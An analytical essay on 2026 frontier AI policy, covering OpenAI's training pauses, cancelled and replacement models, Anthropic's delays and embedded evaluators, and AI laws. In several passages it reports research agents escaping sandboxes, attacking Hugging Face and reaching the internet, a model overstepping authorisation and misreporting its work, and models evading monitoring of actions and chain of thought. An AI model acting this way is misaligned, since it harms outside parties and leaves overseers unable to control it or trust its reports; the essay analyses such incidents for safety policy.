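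The useful decisions came before the test, when someone had to judge whether the environment was properly sealed and decide who would watch the agents and what signs of trouble would stop the run. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, in a passage that the security company Security Arsenal (2026) quotes. Delaying a release does not reduce those risks, and could increase them if staff spend the extra weeks running a powerful model in a badly sealed environment.

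This weakens the case for release review, but it doesn't support the argument that rivals make restraint futile. No rival's release would have reproduced the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have prevented that harm by itself.

### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused certain uses of frontier models in its research systems, including runs in which a model could execute code. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold because of the breach and early evidence that its next flagship, GPT-6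 Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. On 28 August it restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. METR and Redwood had published their findings only two days earlier, which left other outsiders little time to judge whether the repairs were good enough.

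OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a developer that postpones its largest training run also postpones whatever it hoped to build with the resulting model. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the breach affected its written rules as well as its schedule.

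### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical and released

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests when it realised that Astra might be this capable.

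It then released the model in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. It limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

To limit misuse by other users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that look for signs of abuse), and searched for misuse that had already occurred. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The public's safety depended more on how well these safeguards worked than on the Critical rating.

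Astra still had one known weakness at launch: its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought it natural that more capable models explain less of their work in plain language, but said the company needed new methods to make them more "verbose". Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI was adding monitors that can stop potentially unauthorised actions, though they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that at this level of capability "safety has to become our top priority" (Gulf News, *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*). His wording suggests that it had not been the top priority before.

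OpenAI did all this under competitive pressure. On launch day, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that the company had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals' model releases. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release anyway, and the review therefore affected both when the model came out and who could use its most dangerous functions. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the general public for months, but OpenAI did not do the same with Astra.

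### The September pause

Little more than three weeks after restarting the large run, OpenAI had to stop again. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, even though the company had spent August securing its research environments. Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

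This time OpenAI tested its repairs by telling teams of agents to try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws and got out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses, so the exercise also helped people outside the company. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is only partly reassuring, because agents had shown in July that they could put a lot of effort into an escape.

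The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. Reuters gives the same end date in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both reports rely on OpenAI's own statement, and no outsider has confirmed the length of the pause.

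| | Pause disclosed in August | Pause in September |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The July breach and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical | A research model's access to the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days, until 1 October |
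| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Sales to customers |

OpenAI waited 22 days after resuming training to announce it, on 23 October. Until then, a rival that relied on public statements could have thought training was still paused. The delay did no obvious harm, because no agreement depended on the announcement. But if developers had agreed to pause together, the delay would have been long enough for one of them to complete two pauses of this length, or to break the agreement for just as long.

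On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By that date, OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the attack that began the sequence was evidently the most serious of many incidents.

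### The model that did not meet the bar

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, midway through the second pause. Saachi Jain had criticised how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work. CBS News and the other news reports do not name individual tests or give scores, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed.

The two faults are worse in combination. If a model deletes a file without permission and tells the user, the user can restore it, but if the model gives a misleading account of its work, the user may not find out until much later. The model's greater persistence made this more serious, because it was less likely to give up when it met an obstacle, including a deliberate one.

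OpenAI could hardly have repaired the model immediately, because it had stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models. Its conference for software developers was the next day, and a new flagship would have been a natural centrepiece. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reports in *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* that OpenAI instead used the event to upgrade its cheaper model, Sol, to GPT-6.1. The prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) imply that GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, at $2 instead of $10 per million input tokens and $10 instead of $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI therefore launched a new model while it was still not training its most capable ones.

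GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. OpenAI went straight to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

### Did the replacement meet the same bar?

GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, did about as well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes. This problem falls in one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests.

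GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show whether it fixed the cancelled model's faults or only reduced them. OpenAI may have kept the same standard, which the new model narrowly met, or it may have accepted in November what it had rejected in September. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would help to show which. thezvi is pessimistic even about the unchanged results. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes equal scores to mean that safety is getting worse.

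OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading two days later, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg. The timing resembles the launch of GPT-4o a day before Google's conference, but the evidence that a rival's schedule set the date is even weaker here, because nobody has produced an earlier plan showing a later release date. After seven weeks without its intended upgrade, OpenAI would have wanted to release the next one promptly whatever Anthropic was doing.

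### What the cancellation cost

On a favourable reading of the September decision, a review stopped a release even though cancelling it hurt OpenAI. The company had already fallen behind its rivals' pace, and it held its own conference without a new flagship model. Google announced a competing model two days after the cancellation.

Still, the loss was probably modest. OpenAI gave up only what the upgrade would have added to GPT-6 Astra over 50 days. Many customers also got a better version of a cheap model, and cheap models can perform almost as well as expensive ones. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. If the GPT-6.1 models were similarly close, a programmer would hardly have missed the withheld model. People with harder projects would have lost more.

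In the sum for the value of holding back, *C* was small, so the benefit did not have to be large to justify it. *S* could be substantial if OpenAI used the time to reduce the fault, and Google's release did not put the same fault back on the market. The doubts about GPT-6.2 Astra therefore weaken the favourable reading more than the speed of Google's release does.

A sceptic would point to the timing. OpenAI had signs of trouble from May but stopped training only after its agents had attacked another company. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days after disclosing that its models had accessed the websites of two American government agencies without authorisation, and a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. Cancelling the release was good publicity that week, and OpenAI had a substitute ready.

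The dates do not entirely support this view. Beaumont describes the September pause as following the disclosure about the government websites. But OpenAI says the pause began on 20 September, and CBS News reports that OpenAI made the disclosure late in the week before 28 September. If these dates are right, OpenAI stopped training before the news was public, so it was not simply reacting to the latest headlines, though the July breach had certainly made it more cautious.

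Public incidents may also help make review work. In the example of companies A and B, a company can prefer a full review once it gains less from cutting one short. After a summer of breaches, another badly behaved model would have done OpenAI more harm with customers and politicians than the same model would have a year earlier. That explains why its reviewers could prevail in September, without implying that their concerns were insincere. It also suggests that they could lose influence again if a year or two passed without a serious incident.

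Cancelling the release did little to reduce the danger that had led to the July attack, since a company's staff can use a model it never releases. OpenAI reduced that danger more by cutting its training systems off from the internet before restarting them in October.

Release review would face a harder test if a developer had no recent scandal and no substitute to sell, and a rival was about to launch a better model. OpenAI's slower release of GPT-6 Astra comes closer to this than the cancellation, because OpenAI's rivals were releasing models faster and it had no new flagship to sell in the meantime. But the delay, like the cancellation, came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

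## Anthropic's delays in November 2026 and what its rivals did

OpenAI paused its training in 2026 after its agents broke out of their test environments. On 30 November Anthropic announced delays and said that no incident had caused them. It presented them as part of the strategy it has followed since its founding, in which one careful developer makes its rivals more careful too. This is a claim about *R*, the effect on rivals' conduct in the sum for the value of holding back. If *R* is large, review at one company can improve safety across the industry.

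### The race to the top

Anthropic calls this strategy the race to the top, and Amodei describes several ways it is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented recruits, and competitors copy those practices to avoid losing talent. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and he thinks people underestimate how strong it is because nobody has to coordinate it.

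Recruitment is the most concrete of these. Suppose a rival loses ten researchers a year to Anthropic because Anthropic has a safety practice the rival lacks. The rival gains by copying the practice if it costs less than those researchers are worth. A risk report or a team of outside evaluators might cost less than that, but delaying a flagship model by several months probably would not. Recruitment should therefore spread cheap practices much more readily than expensive ones.

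thezvi worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever practices they think the company values, leading its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy: a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company further back can still have some influence by example. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers its version of the top "woefully inadequate". A company that can set an example from second place also has less reason to lead.

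Amodei answers by pointing to Anthropic's record, which he says includes many decisions that lost it revenue or a substantial part of its lead. thezvi thinks the record is mixed. The record could not settle the matter anyway, because nobody knows how fast or how carefully the other companies would have worked if Anthropic had never existed.

### The plan of September 2026

In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra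 year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan for pacing had three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
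3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, which required no one else's cooperation. This step does not slow development by itself, but an agreement on pace would be hard to enforce without it.

Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms, and Elon Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right" without going into detail, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* also lists Google DeepMind as a supporter, and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as opponents. A White House accord later recommended similar evaluators for the whole industry.

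Altman's promise is the clearest case of a rival following Anthropic, because it was specific and responded directly to Anthropic. The practice he promised also takes fairly little effort. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, so it had little to change.

### How much access the evaluators received

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

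Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when a question really requires them. METR also keeps the team separate, so its other researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see what the six see.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and in October only METR was in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need approval to publish. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture alongside METR as having "employee-like access", but six weeks earlier Anthropic had said its partnerships with SecureBio and Accenture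 were at an early stage.

So METR got most of what Amodei had promised, and the others got much less. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but thinks it did not entirely survive "contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

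The small number of evaluators is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says six people cannot audit a frontier developer, though he would rather have them than nobody. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice.

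In a separate study from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, under an arrangement that began before the pacing commitment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

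That is a serious reason, since a report meant to slow a race between developers should not help any of them go faster. But the evidence most useful to a competitor may often be the evidence the public most needs. The embedded evaluators have better terms than this study's researchers had, but they will probably face the same conflict.

### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was mostly about legislation. It also disclosed four measures that Anthropic had taken on its own.

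| Measure | What it holds up | Until when | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The initial training stage of the next model | January instead of November, or later | Smaller-scale research |
| Hold on releases | General release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that detect misuse are good enough | Sales of existing models |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's own staff | No public date | Testing and restricted use |
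| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Security and alignment work |

Some press reports confused Anthropic's two delays. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train, while the hold on finished models has no end date. Johnson's article, as its title shows, applies the six weeks to a finished model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* opens by saying that Anthropic had delayed a release, though it then correctly describes a delay to pretraining. Someone who read only the headlines might wrongly expect the withheld model to go on sale in January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two delays.

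Only the hold on releases resembles the outcome of a release review. The other measures apply before release, at stages like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic is using the delay to work on security and alignment. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry, which would mean his rivals have just as much to fix.

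### How much six weeks slows things down

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure he is right, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. In Armstrong's race, a leader that gives up half its lead has much less room for precautions afterwards.

The delay is small compared with the extra year he hoped for in September, which would take almost nine six-week delays. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025. Anthropic has not stopped everything, but even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year and continued at that rate for the other 46, the year's progress would still be about 1.7 times the old amount.

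The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October. Anthropic can keep testing and improving these models while its next one is delayed.

The 14-day wait probably slows research even less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that model makes them work 1.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one would make them twice as fast. They would then lose only about a day and a half of work by using the older model for two weeks. The wait may still be worthwhile, because it gives testers a chance to find a fault before the new model helps build its successor. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that he wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

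### The stock market listing

Anthropic published its prospectus in October, released new models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. The initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei announced the delays 11 days after the listing.

The press accounts do not give a date for Anthropic's decision to make the delays. The hold on releases probably began after 9 November, unless the models released that day did not count as frontier models. If the pretraining delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, pretraining was originally due to start no earlier than 20 November, the day after the listing. A longer delay would allow an earlier date.

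A sceptic could say that Anthropic waited until it had investors' money before telling them about a costly delay, and a defender that it accepted the cost in full view of its new shareholders. Knowing when Anthropic decided on the delay would help to choose between these readings.

The share price shows little about how investors judged the delays, because several things could have moved it at once. The stock rose by $14.57 on 30 November and closed at $106.45, a gain of 15.9%. Investors may have liked the delays or expected them to cost little, but the shares were recovering from a fall the week before. Anthropic also disclosed that day that unreleased models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underpins major encryption standards (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*).

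### Who can check the delay

Outsiders cannot see when a company planned to start a training run or whether the run has started. Training schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, so a company could present a late project as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the only evidence against it is the company's word. The METR team inside Anthropic could settle the question, because its agreement lets it publish findings on the company's practices. A short statement from METR on whether pretraining had begun would be stronger evidence than further assurances from Amodei.

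Anthropic also judges its own work. In January it will decide whether it is satisfied with its progress, and it sets the standard that its misuse classifiers have to reach. The same problem affects its written policy, which promises delays if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had apparently been crossed.

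METR's figures leave room for disagreement about whether AI has doubled the pace. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. But METR thinks the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at the top of that range the same calculation gives 2.1. Anthropic has to judge whether 2.1 is "plausible". McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

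Amodei wants legislation because, he writes, nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would know it had reached that point.

### Google's autumn

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October and opened it to the public about two weeks later. It unveiled the larger Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and began releasing Gemini 4 Neon, which replaced Argon, on 18 November. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

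These releases do not necessarily conflict with the call to slow down, which Google's AI laboratory had supported. Pacing concerns how fast capabilities grow, and a company can release many models without advancing the frontier. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims third place for the model on a broad index of AI ability, behind larger and slower models. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, called the gain over Carbon small. All these releases also came before 30 November, so they cannot show that Google ignored Anthropic's delays.

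Google did test Neon's behaviour. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its assigned task in 0.09% of cases, which would be 900 times in a million tasks. Nobody outside Google has verified this figure.

Google reserved a cybersecurity version of Neon for vetted professionals, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Within eight months, three competitors had adopted much the same practice, which is what a race to the top would produce. Each also had its own reasons to restrict access, since a model that helps attackers can lead to lawsuits and regulation, and security firms are good customers. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 before Anthropic existed, so staged release did not begin with Anthropic.

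### Did restraint cost Anthropic its customers?

At the end of November, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. A month earlier, Google had received only about a quarter of what users spent on the two companies' models, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

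The claim covers only one day, which Zonebourse gives as Sunday 29 November and EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) gives as 30 November. EconoTimes also warns that OpenRouter does not measure revenue across the industry. Zonebourse cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 55% of spending among large companies that buy direct access to models, and Google 9%. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 65.1% of July spending on a Vercel service similar to OpenRouter, but that was before Gemini 4.

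These figures are weak evidence of how much the delays hurt Anthropic. Customers could not have reacted to an announcement that Amodei had not yet made or had made only hours earlier. The hold on releases may have left Anthropic with less to offer in late November, but Neon was also new and cost 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5. Still, developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so the sudden change shows how quickly a company might lose some of its customers during a longer hold.

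### OpenAI's proposal on the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), are that the limits should rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to show its safeguards are adequate before it passes each threshold. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

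OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its own results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

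The measure has weaknesses as a common limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports these problems and notes that the proposal does not specify what the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

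The timing suggests that OpenAI's proposal was a reply to Anthropic, but Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) points out that Pachocki had published the underlying idea on 22 November. The two companies agree on more than they did in the summer. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, complained that caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful. Accounts of the proposal mention no new delay at OpenAI.

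### What would count as following

A rival would be following Anthropic's example if, after 30 November, it took a similar step that put it at some disadvantage and that no incident of its own had forced it to take. For instance, Google could postpone pretraining its next flagship until it had finished its security repairs, or OpenAI could stop using each new model for capability research for two weeks. The evidence would be stronger if embedded evaluators confirmed the step, and stronger still if the rival's managers said they had acted because recruits or customers kept mentioning Anthropic.

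By this standard, OpenAI's pause in September does not count, because it came earlier and followed a breach. OpenAI's promise to publish perplexity figures counts slightly because it gives up some secrecy, but the company had announced the idea before Amodei's essay. Altman's promise on evaluators met a similar test in September, though Reuters' report on the later negotiations shows that a company can scale back a promise to copy a practice when it has to carry it out.

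If a rival brought forward a training run or a launch to take advantage of Anthropic's six weeks of delay, that would be evidence against the theory. It would be difficult to detect, because a company that speeds up has no reason to announce it.

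## Laws and agreements that apply to every developer

Anthropic's decision to delay a release doesn't bind its rivals, who can respond by speeding up. If a rule required the same care from every developer, none would lose customers to a less careful one. How close an existing rule comes to this depends on whom it covers, whether it applies before release, whether anyone can stop the release, and who verifies compliance.

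| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies before release? | Who can stop a release? | Who verifies compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Yes, on paper | Only the developer | Nobody in particular |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Partly | The European Commission, in practice after the launch | The Commission's AI Office |
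| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Partly | Only the developer | The state, largely from companies' own reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Partly | Only the developer | A new state office |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Partly | Only the developer | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies that signed | Yes, on paper | Only the developer | An internal team and an outside auditor |

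Only the European law lets a public authority take a model off the market, and none of the six laws and agreements requires developers to get permission before a release.

### How the existing rules work

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it set for itself. Most of the leading American developers published a framework, though Musk's xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished it in August. Anthropic dropped its own version of the second promise in February 2026, and nobody had the job of deciding whether this broke the Seoul commitments.

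The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen during training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

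The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a common minimum, because it binds any company that wants European customers, wherever the company is based. But developers don't need approval before they release a model. The Commission has to notice a problem and build a case, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. It also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research, like the one OpenAI blamed for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

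California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The framework requirement is close to Han and colleagues' idea of punishing only developers that break a promise to be safe, except that large developers must make the promise.

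The weakness of SB 53 is that each developer writes its own promises. A company with a strict framework runs a greater legal risk than one with a vague framework, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in within half an hour.

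New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. An early version would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban. Illinois' audits will fill the most obvious gap in California's approach, which is that outsiders depend on what companies report about themselves. However, the audits don't start until 2028, a long wait in an industry where OpenAI replaced its flagship model in eleven weeks.

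Six chief executives and other company leaders signed the 308-word White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026. It says companies "should" monitor capabilities during training and deployment, empower an internal verification team, submit to an external auditor and put a board committee in charge, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical opinion piece from AI Central. The accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. AI Central writes that every signatory already had these controls. If so, the accord did little to raise the minimum standard, though it suggests that making the measures law may make sense later.

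### The employees' letter and Amodei's five principles

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in *How to pace the US frontier*, they ask governments to support international cooperation on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Developing the means to slow down is easier to agree on than slowing down immediately. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a given level of capability. It suggests that domestic rules might come first.

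Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list of policies chosen so that a government would have little reason to regret them. They agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research.

Amodei's proposals are more specific, and they have become stricter. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough. He wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, modelled on aviation safety. His November essay extends that power to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary of its five principles:

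1. Developers assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
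4. For 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

A law like this would do well on all four tests. It would also cover internal testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began. But Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds in the fifth principle, so no one can tell how much that part would slow developers down.

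The waiting period slows development most when a new model would accelerate it most, which is when testers most need the time. If the model would raise researchers' speed from 1.8 to 2 times normal, a 90-day wait sets research back about nine days. If it would raise their speed from 2 to 3 times normal, the same wait sets research back 30 days. A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "much more capable" than the last. A law could prevent this by counting the total gain since the previous wait.

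Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers the waiting periods too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Judging by the figures above, he is right that the wait alone would not prevent this acceleration, but the fifth principle could if a regulator set the thresholds low enough.

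thezvi's main concern is enforcement. He supports independently audited risk reports but does not know how a law could define one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Embedded evaluators might help, since they could compare a report with what the company's staff actually do.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December. Of these, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, was the closest to Amodei's first three principles. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and provides for independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal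 use if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

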